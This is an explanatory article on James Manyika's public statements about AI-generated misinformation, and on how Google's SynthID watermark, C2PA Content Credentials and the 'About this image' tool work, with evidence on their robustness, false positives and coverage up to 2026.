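# James Manyika on AI-generated misinformation, watermarking and content provenance

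## What has James Manyika said about AI-generated misinformation?

James Manyika is senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, according to Scientific American in June 2026. Born in Zimbabwe, he earned a doctorate in AI and robotics at Oxford, consulted for many years at McKinsey and joined Google in 2022. In a 2023 Washington Post profile, reprinted by the Zimbabwean newspaper The Herald, Gerrit De Vynck described the job as part ambassador and part internal strategist. Manyika presents Google's message to academics, journalists and officials, and explains to Google's executives how their technology is affecting the world. He reports to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In April 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took charge of the company's core AI research, and Manyika took over the rest of the research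 division. Manyika also presents and promotes SynthID, the company's watermark for AI-generated content, which Google DeepMind built.

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Misinformation only partly overlaps with both. For example, an AI-generated picture of a staged moon landing can mislead people even if it doesn't imitate a real person, and a genuine photograph can mislead them if its caption is false.

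Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how someone made or changed it. It can be recorded as a watermark, which is a signal in the content itself that software can detect, or as metadata, which is stored in the file alongside the content and can be lost when somebody copies or re-saves it. When Google explained why it had joined C2PA, an industry coalition that writes a standard for provenance information, it said provenance can show whether a photo came from a camera, was edited with software or was produced by generative AI. Viewers still have to judge for themselves whether the photo gives a true account of what it shows.

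### Google I/O, May 2023

In 2023, Google used I/O, its annual developer conference, largely to present AI products. De Vynck wrote that it fell to Manyika to talk about the downsides. He did so on stage and in a blog post the same day, 10 May. In the post, *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*, Manyika (2023) called misinformation "top of mind for many", including Google. He wrote that generative AI makes new content easier than ever to create and so raises further questions about whether people can trust what they find online.

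His first remedy was "About this image", a search tool due in the following months. It would show when and where an image or similar ones had first appeared, and where else they had appeared on news, fact-checking and social sites. His example was the picture of the staged moon landing. A user who looked it up would find news articles pointing out that AI had made it. In that example, the tool depends on journalists having already investigated the picture. It would provide much less context for a picture that nobody had written about yet.

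Manyika also promised that Google would soon build watermarking, metadata "and other techniques" into its latest generative models. He reported progress on a third approach, a classifier, which is a program that learns to tell synthetic content from real content without needing a deliberate mark. Google's classifier recognised synthetic audio with nearly 99% accuracy. But the audio came from Google's own model, AudioLM, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would detect voices cloned with another company's software.

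Pichai went further on the same stage than Manyika, whose wording was more limited ("soon", "our latest generative models"). In the keynote text that Google (2023) published, Pichai pledged that "every one of our AI-generated images" would carry metadata, and said that Google was building its models to include watermarking from the start. He said watermarks survive "modest image editing", which leaves open whether they survive heavier editing. The metadata pledge was the easiest to check of all the promises Google made that day, because a single AI-generated Google image without metadata would break it.

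### The Universal Translator

The hardest case in Manyika's presentation was Google's own Universal Translator, an experimental dubbing service that translated a speaker's voice into another language and altered the lips to match. According to Slator, a news site for the language industry, Manyika played a clip of an online college course in English and then in Spanish, with the lecturer's lips moving in time to the Spanish words. TechSpot observed that editing a video to put words in someone's mouth is in essence a deepfake. An honest dub keeps the speaker's meaning and has the speaker's consent, but viewers can't confirm either by watching the video.

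TechSpot reported that early use of the tool was associated with more students completing their courses. To limit the danger, Manyika wrote in his post, Google had built the tool with guardrails and opened it to "authorized partners only". Two weeks later, Manyika and Dean (2023) added in *Google Research at I/O 2023* that the product included human review for quality and safety checks against misuse. (Jeff Dean is Google's chief scientist.) Slator reported that watermarks would follow soon.

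For the tool that came closest to a deepfake generator, Google relied first on limiting access and second on watermarking. Limiting access works before anyone makes a fake and requires nothing of the audience, whereas a watermark helps afterwards, when a viewer or platform thinks to check for it.

One Twitter user, whom Slator quoted, understood the caution but thought it futile because "that tech is going to be available everywhere anyway". TechSpot noted that the Chinese company Tencent was already offering to make convincing deepfakes. Google cannot keep such tools out of the world by withholding its own, but doing so may still limit how many people use them. Six of Google's products had more than two billion users each in 2023, and a dubbing tool inside any of them would have put the technique within reach of many people who would never have looked for it.

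### The Marketplace interview

Manyika gave his clearest answer on elections two days after the conference, in *Google’s “bold and responsible” approach to AI* (2023), an interview with the American business news programme Marketplace. When the host, Meghan McCarty Carino, asked what kept him up at night, he named inaccurate, toxic or biased outputs; misuse, with the Universal Translator and deepfakes as his example; and "second-order effects" that society does not yet understand.

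She then asked about image watermarking, and he replied that watermarks would let Google "provide some context", which is easy to defend. He also made the stronger claim that "About this image" would supply enough context "so you can know whether this was generated by an AI". That is true only when the image carries a mark that the tool can read, or when somebody has already traced the image.

McCarty Carino then said that misinformation was among the biggest worries about generative AI and that the United States had an election year coming. She asked whether technology companies had a responsibility to build tools that counteract harms introduced by their other technology. Manyika said that misinformation was "very much on our minds" and that this was why Google was working on watermarking. It was also why the company tried to hold back, he said: "just because we can doesn't mean we should".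 Before a release, he said, Google asked itself whether it should release the technology at all and whether it had done everything possible to make it safe. He added that it was "not enough for just technology companies to focus on this", because other organisations and individuals would use the systems too. Governments would need to be involved, and it would have to be "a collective effort".

The host had asked about the harms that AI companies' own products introduce, and Manyika never quite said that the companies have a duty to address them. He came close by describing what a responsible company would do, but the second half of his answer turned to what everyone else must contribute. That shift is partly justified, since a company cannot police every use of a tool it has released, let alone its competitors' tools, but it did not answer her question. On the election, he offered no measure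 specific to voting, and he did not say what he wanted governments to do.

The programme returned to the conversation on 15 May, in Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023). Manyika said he shared many of the concerns of those who had called for a pause in AI development, but doubted that a pause was the way to address them. McCarty Carino asked whether a race with Microsoft and OpenAI was conducive to responsibility. Manyika resisted the word "race" and said that half the world thought Google was too slow and the other half thought it was too fast, which he saw as a "healthy tension". Complaints from both sides do not, however, show that Google's speed is right.

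### "Bold and responsible"

The motto behind these answers first appeared in a Google blog post in January 2023. De Vynck reported that it came out of months of discussion between Manyika, Pichai, Hassabis and a few other executives, and that it soon turned up in every executive interview on AI and in the company's quarterly financial reports. Manyika has always acknowledged a tension between being bold and being responsible. In his I/O post he called this tension natural and argued that a company can only be bold in the long term if it is responsible from the start.

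De Vynck's profile cited three skeptics. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI, said that Google's products, including its chatbot Bard, were already causing harm. She said big technology companies were calling for regulation while "quickly shipping products with little to no oversight". Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney who had been a visiting researcher at Google, said the motto "just sounds like a slogan". Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired after she co-wrote a paper critical of its AI, said the company had lost much of the benefit of the doubt.

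Manyika replied that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up". To him it meant benefiting everybody, doing useful things and pushing the frontiers to that end. He cited Bard as evidence of restraint, saying Google had launched it on an older model that had had more training and tweaking, and had held back a more powerful but less proven one. De Vynck also reported that ChatGPT had spurred Google to release Bard in March 2023, that Bard often made things up, and that Google still labelled it an experiment.

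Most of the critics' examples concern chatbots that state falsehoods or give dangerous advice. Provenance tools don't help with these, because a person talking to Bard already knows that a machine wrote the answer. The complaint about haste has a narrower basis for synthetic images, which is that Google announced image generation for Slides and Meet at I/O 2023 when it had only promised watermarks and metadata. The best evidence on Manyika's side is the Universal Translator, a working product that Google held back because of what people might do with it.

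### Watermarks and misuse, 2024

By the next I/O, in May 2024, Google had introduced SynthID, a watermark for images and audio. Manyika again presented the segment on responsibility. The live blogger for Engadget's *Google I/O 2024 live updates* (2024) was surprised that the speakers had taken so long to reach the subject, after what the blogger called a "fiasco" with Gemini's image generator earlier in the year.

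In the 2024 keynote, Manyika linked Google's own products to misinformation more directly than he had in 2023. According to Coconote's *Google I/O 2023 AI Innovations Overview*, a machine transcript of the keynote with the wrong year in its title, he said that Google's new models, Imagen 3 for images and Veo for video, produced more realistic results, that people might misuse them to spread misinformation, and that SynthID would make the results easier to identify. This comes close to accepting the premise of McCarty Carino's question. Shah (2024), in *Google's AI Watermarks Will Identify Deepfakes*, quoted him as saying that Google was developing tools "to prevent the misuse of our models". The machine transcript has "to help prevent", which is more defensible because a watermark does not stop anybody from making or posting a fake. It may discourage some people, and it gives others a way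 to find out that the content is fake.

*Building on our commitment to delivering responsible AI* (Ibrahim and Manyika, 2024), the post that accompanied the talk, made the same case in milder language. Manyika wrote it with Lila Ibrahim, who was Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. It discussed misuse in general and mentioned neither misinformation nor deepfakes. They announced that SynthID would extend to text and video, as part of a wider effort to help people "understand the provenance of digital content". They also said that Google would open-source its text watermark within months and was working with Adobe, Microsoft and others in C2PA on a common standard. These plans made the "collective effort" of 2023 more concrete, at least for industry, because they could help other companies mark the output of their own models, which also produce fakes.

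In December 2024 Manyika spoke at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, with the journalist Gillian Tett. When an audience member asked about keeping AI under control, he listed risks much like those he had given Marketplace. According to the Chatham House transcript, he began with "performance risks", such as inaccurate or made-up outputs. He then turned to "misapplication and misuse", citing deepfakes and bad actors ranging from "two people in a garage" to terrorist organisations, companies and governments. He went on to broad changes in education and work, and to the loss of human control over AI, which he thought remote but worth working on now.

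Manyika's hour-long conversation with Tett included one mention of deepfakes and none of watermarks or provenance. When Tett brought up the American presidential election, held a month earlier, she asked about Silicon Valley's influence on politics. Manyika answered by explaining why advanced research had become concentrated in a few companies that could afford the computing power. He was more direct about regulation, saying Google considered AI "too important not to regulate, and, also, too important not to regulate well", by which he meant rules that address the risks and still permit the benefits. He did not propose a rule for labelling synthetic media. He had recently co-chaired a United Nations advisory body on AI governance and spoke warmly of how quickly its 39 members had agreed on principles.

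### The position behind the statements

Manyika's statements from 2023 and 2024 are consistent. He said that people need context to judge what they see, and that watermarks, metadata and image histories can supply some of it. He also said that Google limited access to a tool because bad actors could use it to make deepfakes, and that technology companies could not deal with misinformation alone.

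Manyika seems to regard provenance as an aid to viewers' judgement rather than a verdict on the content, because he used the verbs "assess" and "evaluate". If so, the approach depends on viewers checking the provenance information, which he did not discuss. He also seems to think more dangerous tools need tighter access. Google gave the dubbing service, which altered recordings of real people, to selected partners, but invited the public to sign up for Imagen 3 and relied on watermarks. Nobody at Google stated this as a rule, and commercial reasons may have played a part.

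In these statements, Manyika did not say how well watermarks resist deliberate removal or how much of the world's synthetic media would ever carry them. He also did not claim that provenance information would protect an election. Google DeepMind cautioned that watermarking is "not a silver bullet". There is no sign that Manyika used the phrase, although his insistence on a collective effort suggests a similar view.

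### 2025 and 2026

Later remarks by Manyika on deepfakes or watermarks are hard to find. Google's *Responsible AI*, a February 2025 post he wrote with Hassabis, mentions provenance technology in one clause, in a list of safeguards that also includes safety filters, privacy controls and education about AI, and does not mention misinformation. The post mainly discusses a revision of Google's AI principles and the company's framework for severe risks from its most powerful models, such as theft of the models or a system that deliberately undermines human control. Laurie Richardson, who heads trust and safety at Google, and Helen King of Google DeepMind wrote the foreword to the company's 2026 report on responsible AI, according to AI Magazine (2026).

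Manyika still spoke regularly in public about other subjects. He discussed employment in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, and in September 2026 he co-wrote an essay on societies of AI agents in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026). The change of subject may reflect his interviewers' interests as much as his own.

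Manyika's general view of responsibility has hardly changed. In October 2026, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* that Manyika had again described oversight as a job for industry, government and society together, this time in an interview with Bloomberg. He had resisted the word "race" in 2023, but now used it himself: "It's a race to get it right." He also said that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities". For synthetic media, that would mean marks and detectors that keep pace with the generators, though Kanchwala does not report him applying the principle this way.

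## How do SynthID, Content Credentials and "About this image" work?

SynthID, Content Credentials and "About this image" provide different information about a picture. A SynthID detector checks whether the picture carries the watermark of a generator that uses SynthID. Content Credentials, the signed metadata that C2PA standardised, describe how the file was made and edited. "About this image" shows where the picture has appeared before and what people have written about it. One may provide useful information about a picture when another provides none.

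### Watermarks in images, video and audio

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) described Google DeepMind's image watermark two years after its launch. The system consists of two neural networks. The encoder adds a faint pattern to a finished image's pixels, leaving the image almost unchanged. The decoder gives any image a score, which is high if the pattern seems to be there. It doesn't need the original image or the prompt.

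Google DeepMind trains the networks on marked and unmarked images. Software alters both sorts at random, for example by cropping, compressing or recolouring them, and the decoder has to tell them apart. In the paper's notation, training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise

E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, τ is a random alteration and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false alarms. The condition limits the visible difference d between the original and the marked image to ε. Raising ε makes the mark easier to detect, but also easier to see. Automatic measures of visible difference proved unreliable, so team members looked at both versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team usually aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points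 of chance.

The tool reports a watermark when the decoder's score exceeds a threshold, which Google DeepMind sets after training. It chooses an acceptable rate of false positives (reports of a watermark that isn't there), runs the decoder on many unmarked images and sets the threshold so that only that share of them exceeds it. The paper's tests used a rate of 0.1%, or about one in every thousand unmarked images. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but more false negatives (watermarks that the detector misses). The system can also abstain when a score doesn't clearly resemble those of either known marked or known unmarked images.

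The decoder can separately recover a payload, a string of bits that can distinguish one model or corporate customer from another. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits.

Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use the same watermark for all its image models, including future ones, and let other companies use it too. Some rival methods add the watermark during generation, which can avoid any loss of image quality but ties the detector to a particular model. Google's method always changes the image slightly, and the change is very hard to hide in nearly uniform pictures. Gowal and colleagues note that Google can choose to leave those pictures unmarked.

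SynthID also marks the pixels of video and alters the frequency components of audio, according to the FAQ of Google's detection website, as summarised in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The website shows which segments of a video or audio file carry the mark. This would help if somebody had spliced a few synthetic seconds into a genuine recording.

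### Watermarks in text

Text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID hides its mark in the draw. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, a paper in Nature, called the method tournament sampling. It works like this:

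1. A function combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a seed, a number that looks random but that anybody with the key can compute again.
2. The seed determines a set of scores for every token in the vocabulary. Each score is 0 or 1, and there is one for each round of the tournament.
3. The system draws candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates.
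4. The system pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance settles ties. The last token left becomes the next token of the text.

The paper's experiments generally used 30 rounds. Running such a tournament directly would require more than a billion candidates for every token, but an equivalent calculation on the probabilities can avoid drawing them. On Gemma 7B, a small open model, the watermark slowed text generation by 0.57%.

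To test a passage, a detector with the key recomputes the seeds and scores and takes the average. For a text of T tokens and a tournament of m rounds,

Score = (1/mT) × the sum of all the tokens' scores in all the rounds

Unmarked text should average about 0.5, because its writer chose the words without regard to the scores. Marked text should average higher, because tokens with a score of 1 tend to win. The detector doesn't need the language model. The plain average shows the principle, but Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a more refined score trained on examples.

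A tournament with one round and two candidates is enough to show when the method fails. If both candidates are the same token, the round changes nothing, and the expected score is 1/2. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates have a 0, so the expected score is 3/4. The chance of drawing the same token twice is Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. The expected score is therefore

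1/2 × Σp² + 3/4 × (1 − Σp²) = 1/2 + 1/4(1 − Σp²)

Suppose a model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 50% each. Then Σp² is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625. If the model is instead completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" 99% and one other token 1%, the expected score is about 0.505, hardly more than for unmarked text.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, but some texts need far more length than others. Over 200 tokens, the average score of unmarked text has a standard deviation of about 0.035. A watermarked text made up entirely of even choices would score about 3.5 standard deviations above 0.5, and one made up of near-certain choices only 0.14 standard deviations above. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, a detector would catch the first text about nine times in ten and the second only 1.4% of the time, barely more often than it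 flags unmarked text. The second text would have to run to about 128,000 tokens, the length of a novel, to be as detectable as the first is at 200.

Real prose mixes easy and hard choices, and 30 rounds provide more evidence than one. But each round adds less than the one before, and further rounds cannot create alternatives where the model has almost none. Simons (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Anthropic had based the watermark for its Claude models on the same method. According to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, Anthropic acknowledges that its mark may also fail on short or factual passages. This matters for misinformation because a false claim often fits into a headline or a single post, which would be much harder to mark than an invented news article several pages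 long.

The tournament doesn't favour any particular word in the long run, because the scores change with the preceding tokens. Dathathri and colleagues proved that, with two candidates in each match, a token's chance of selection, averaged over the seeds, exactly equals the probability the model gave it. To check whether users noticed a difference, Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of Gemini, its chatbot, and an equal share to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked version and were well within chance. Google then adopted the watermark in Gemini. The test is good evidence that the watermark did not make answers noticeably worse, but it did not measure detection, which the team tested on smaller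 open models.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are a record, called a manifest, that a camera, an editing program or an AI generator attaches to an image file without changing the picture itself. The manifest contains statements about the file's history, for instance that an AI model created the image or that somebody cropped it in a certain program. It also contains a hash, a short string that software computes from the file's data and that would come out different if anybody altered the image. The company behind the camera or program usually signs the manifest with a private key, and a certificate identifies the signer and supplies the matching public key.

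Software that checks the record recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. It then tests the signature with the public key and checks whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. When somebody edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient", so a viewer can trace the image's history step by step. If the program doesn't support the standard, the record either disappears or no longer matches the image.

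A valid signature shows that the named signer issued the record and that nobody has changed the record or the image since. It does not show that the statements in the record are true, and an image may deceive people even when its record is accurate. For example, somebody could display the AI-generated moon landing on a good monitor and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The record would correctly state that a camera took the photograph. The signature also does not cover a caption that somebody adds later on social media.

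A missing record proves even less, because many genuine photographs never had one. Gowal and colleagues point out that metadata is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose. Anyone can also add unsigned metadata. Search Engine Land's *Google updates deepfakes search algorithms and controls and expands About this image* reminded readers that whoever posts an image can add or remove its metadata. A signature makes it much harder to forge a record in another company's name, but it cannot keep the record attached to the file.

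Gowal and colleagues therefore expect companies to use watermarks alongside signed metadata. A manifest can hold a picture's full history but is easily lost. A watermark stays in the picture through a screenshot, though it can hold little more than an identifier. C2PA's standard also lets a watermark carry a pointer to a stored copy of the manifest, so that software can find the manifest after the file has lost it.

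### A lookup with "About this image"

Suppose that Manyika's example, the picture of a staged moon landing, is sent to a group chat. A recipient can take a screenshot and search with it in Google Lens. PhoneArena's *Google expands "About This Image" feature to Circle to Search and Lens* described a shorter way on some Android phones, where the recipient can hold down the home button, circle the picture and tap the "About this image" tab.

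Besides the earlier appearances and news coverage that Manyika described, "About this image" shows any metadata Google can find and identifies the picture as AI-generated if it carries a SynthID watermark. It also shows when Google first indexed the picture, according to Android Central's *Google Lens and Circle to Search are getting an 'About this image' feature*.

For the moon landing, the news articles settle the matter. The date is a weaker clue because it records when Google found the picture, not when somebody made it. A picture supposedly from 1969 that first appeared online in 2023 deserves some suspicion, but an archive could have put a genuine 1969 photograph online for the first time that year.

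A new fake has no such history, but neither does a genuine news photograph taken the same morning, so only a watermark or metadata could help at that stage. The history is most useful when somebody reposts an old photograph with a false caption, for example by presenting a picture of a flood from ten years ago as this week's storm. A SynthID detector would not flag that picture, because no AI was involved.

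Hebbar (2024), in *New ways to access About this image*, announced the tool's extension to Lens and Circle to Search in July 2024. It was then available in 40 languages. It is unclear whether the tool still exists under that name in late 2026. Google brought SynthID checks to Lens and Circle to Search in May 2026, according to Engadget's *Google's Circle to Search feature can tell you if an image was AI-generated*. Those checks can show that Google's AI made a picture of a moon landing, but they don't replace the articles that explain the hoax.

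### Why the 99% figure applied only to AudioLM

Unlike a watermark, a manifest or an image history, the audio classifier that Manyika mentioned in May 2023 doesn't depend on information recorded earlier. It relies on small regularities that a generator leaves in the sound, and it learned those of AudioLM, a Google model that continues a short recording of speech or music. Another company's voice-cloning software may leave different regularities, or fewer, so the figure of nearly 99% can't be assumed to apply to it.

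Dathathri and colleagues describe the same problem in text classifiers, which do poorly on material unlike their training data and may become less useful as models write more like people. Gowal and colleagues add that even a reliable classifier would not establish provenance, because it may not identify which system made the content.

A figure of 99% can also make a warning seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of real clips and 99% of synthetic ones, and one clip in a hundred is synthetic. Among 10,000 clips, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 real ones, so half of its warnings would be false.

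### The rollout, 2023–2026

Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023. It extended the watermark to text and video on 14 May 2024 (Google DeepMind, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024) and published the code for the text version with the Nature paper that October. For the first two years, few people outside Google could check a file with a dedicated detector. On 20 May 2025, Google introduced a detection portal, initially for journalists, media professionals and researchers (Kohli, *SynthID Detector*, 2025).

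Google opened image checks to the general public in November 2025, when it added them to the Gemini app. A user uploads a picture and asks whether Google's AI made it. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" in the reply. The reply can therefore combine the result of the watermark check with the chatbot's opinion, which deserves less trust. Video checks followed in December. In May 2026 Google began adding checks to Search and Chrome, and OpenAI adopted SynthID for its own media.

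Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google opened the detector portal to everyone on 7 October 2026. The portal detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, this made it more useful than the existing tools, because Gemini could read only Google's marks and OpenAI's website could read only OpenAI's. Users have to sign in, and the terms forbid automated bulk checks. These limits probably help protect the watermark, since someone with unlimited access could keep adjusting a picture until the detector no longer found the mark.

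Google's published totals have grown quickly:

| Date | Content marked with SynthID | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 10 billion images and video frames | Gowal and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Over 20 billion pieces of content | Google |
| May 2026 | Over 100 billion images and videos, and 60,000 years of audio | Rijo |
| October 2026 | Over 180 billion images and videos, and 240,000 years of audio | Constantin |

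The units changed, so only the last two rows are comparable. Based on those rows, Google marked more than half a billion images and videos a day between May and October 2026. People made about one million checks a day in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. The great majority of watermarks therefore go unchecked, though most marked content probably never misleads anybody.

Apple adopted SynthID in the autumn with version 27.2 of its operating systems. IT之家's *肉眼不可见* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reported that Apple adds SynthID to pictures from its image generator, Image Playground, and to real photographs that users edit with certain AI tools, including one that removes unwanted objects. A holiday photo with a stranger removed can therefore carry the same kind of mark as a fully generated image. Google's portal also shows only that AI made or edited the file, not which.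 IT之家 also described an iPhone 18 Pro feature that uses SynthID to mark data from the camera, so that owners can prove a photograph is genuine. If marks for genuine photographs become common, detectors will have to report what a mark means as well as whether one is present.

Text is harder for the public to check. The portal accepts only images, video and audio. Claude's text watermark was in use by November 2026, but Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people had no way to test for it. OpenAI introduced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026 for users in the European Union, where the AI Act requires companies to make generated text identifiable by machine. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, researchers will get access to its detector first.

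## How reliable are the marks, and how much AI-generated content carries them?

A detector can miss an AI-generated picture because the picture has lost its mark or because the generator never added one. SynthID seems fairly robust, meaning that its marks generally survive everyday changes to a file. Its larger weakness is coverage, the share of AI-generated content that carries a mark available detectors can read.

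### Robustness

In July 2026 a hoax picture of Mitch McConnell, an American senator largely out of public view since going to hospital in June, spread across several social platforms. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, Google's watermark was still readable after people had screenshotted and reposted the picture, and it exposed the hoax. One success doesn't give a detection rate, because marked hoaxes that the detector misses seldom make the news.

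Ars Technica reached a similar conclusion on 29 July in *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). A French report on the same finding, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, described the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression.

EBU (2026), an overview of detectors from the European Broadcasting Union, warned that strong compression, filters or edits could make Google's watermark hard to detect, and reported that the detector had missed a copy of an image made with Google's AI. The overview cited a Reuters analysis of Meta's watermark, in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. Text watermarks are more fragile than image watermarks and often don't survive rewriting.

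Outside tests of SynthID are small compared with Google DeepMind's own, in which Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common alterations to photorealistic images. Whether SynthID withstands deliberate attacks is disputed. In spring 2026 a software developer claimed to have found a way to strip it from AI images and insert it into other pictures, which Google denied. Weatherbed's answer in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* was "Kind of, but not really." Forged marks would arguably do more damage than missing ones. People already have reason to doubt a detector that finds nothing, but they tend to trust one that finds a watermark, so a forged watermark could discredit a genuine photograph.

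### False positives

Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran OpenAI's SynthID checker on 200 genuine photographs and 200 pictures from an OpenAI image model. The checker found no watermark in any of the photographs. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.83%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

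The detector found a watermark in only 36 of the 200 AI pictures (18%), but OpenAI was just starting to add watermarks when people posted these pictures on X in April 2026. It found none in the 145 pictures posted before 25 April, and found one in 36 of the 55 (65%) posted from that day on. Some of the other 19 may have been older pictures that people posted late, so even the 65% doesn't measure how often the detector works. The test does show how much a detector can miss when a company has only recently begun marking its output. Content Credentials didn't help identify any of the 200, because X removes metadata.

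Ali's genuine photographs were also easy cases because they dated from 2014 or earlier, before phones came with generative editing tools. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, looked at more recent pictures in October. Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they hadn't been. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

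If the politicians were right, these were false positives. Or a phone or app may have used AI for a small correction and added a mark without the owner noticing. Either way, the result could cast doubt on an essentially genuine photograph. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but even the 0.1% rate that Google DeepMind allowed in its tests would produce many false alarms at Google's scale.

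Some wrong answers have come from Gemini, the chatbot many people use to reach the detector. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored picture of an activist crying during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reported that Gemini gave contradictory answers about whether Google's AI had altered it. In July, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that when a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini seemed to repeat its result for the first file for the later ones. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. These failures don't show that the watermark itself is unreliable, but a user who gets a wrong answer can't tell where the error arose.

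### Coverage

The companies using SynthID include Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and Apple, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as a partner. Many popular generators are missing from that list. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made photorealistic images and videos with ten widely used AI tools for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They found SynthID in the output of only three, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. Nine of the ten attached some machine-readable metadata, which helps but is much easier to lose than a watermark.

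Other companies have their own watermarks, such as Meta's Content Seal, and these often need their own detectors. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers of generative AI. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and a watermark adds nothing to coverage if the public cannot check it. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

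Marking is harder to enforce for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anybody can run the model on their own computer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can mark every picture before the user receives it, but the user of an open-weight model controls the software that produces the picture and can choose a version that adds no mark. The developer cannot enforce marking after publication, and a later law or industry agreement doesn't change copies people have already downloaded.

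Dariusz Hałas emphasised this in *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026), an article in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine. He compared Google's detector to a smoke alarm that responds only to scented candles from Google's own shop, and argued that professional disinformation operations and fraudsters run open models on rented servers. He is probably right about many well-organised operations. But he went too far in calling the detector useless against deliberate disinformation, because the McConnell hoax was deliberate and carried the watermark.

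Google's published totals don't show what share of AI-generated content is marked, because nobody has a matching count of unmarked images and videos. That share affects how much a viewer can conclude from a missing mark. Suppose that half of a set of 1,000 images are AI-made and that the detector produces no false positives. If 60% of the AI-made images carry a readable mark, the detector finds 300 of them. The remaining 700 images include 200 AI-made ones, so an unmarked image still has a 29% chance of being AI-made. If only 10% carry a readable mark, 450 of the 950 unmarked images are AI-made, and the chance is 47%, barely below the 50% chance before the check.

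In general, if p is the share of images that are AI-made and c is the share of those with a readable mark,

Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

By the same formula, losing some marks does much less harm than having few generators add them. If generators mark 60% of AI images and one mark in ten is lost, the share with a readable mark falls to 54%, and the chance that an image without one is AI-made rises from 29% to 32%.

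The calculation treats all AI images alike, but someone who intends to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't mark its images. Deliberate fakes are therefore probably less likely to carry a mark than AI images in general, so an unmarked image from a suspicious source is even less reassuring than these figures suggest.

OpenAI designed its checker to draw no definite conclusion when it finds neither a watermark nor metadata, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats missing Content Credentials as inconclusive.

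Classifiers could fill some of the gap, since they don't need a mark. In Ali's sample, a commercial classifier from Hive recognised 168 of the 200 AI pictures and wrongly flagged none of the genuine ones. But classifiers can be easy to fool. For Notebookcheck's *The 'Nano Banana Pro' experiment*, in January 2026, a reporter used ordinary photo software to edit a single picture from a Google generator, and none of six detection services then gave it more than a 5% chance of being AI-made. Notebookcheck did not test whether the SynthID detector could still find the watermark.

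### From a mark in the file to a label on the screen

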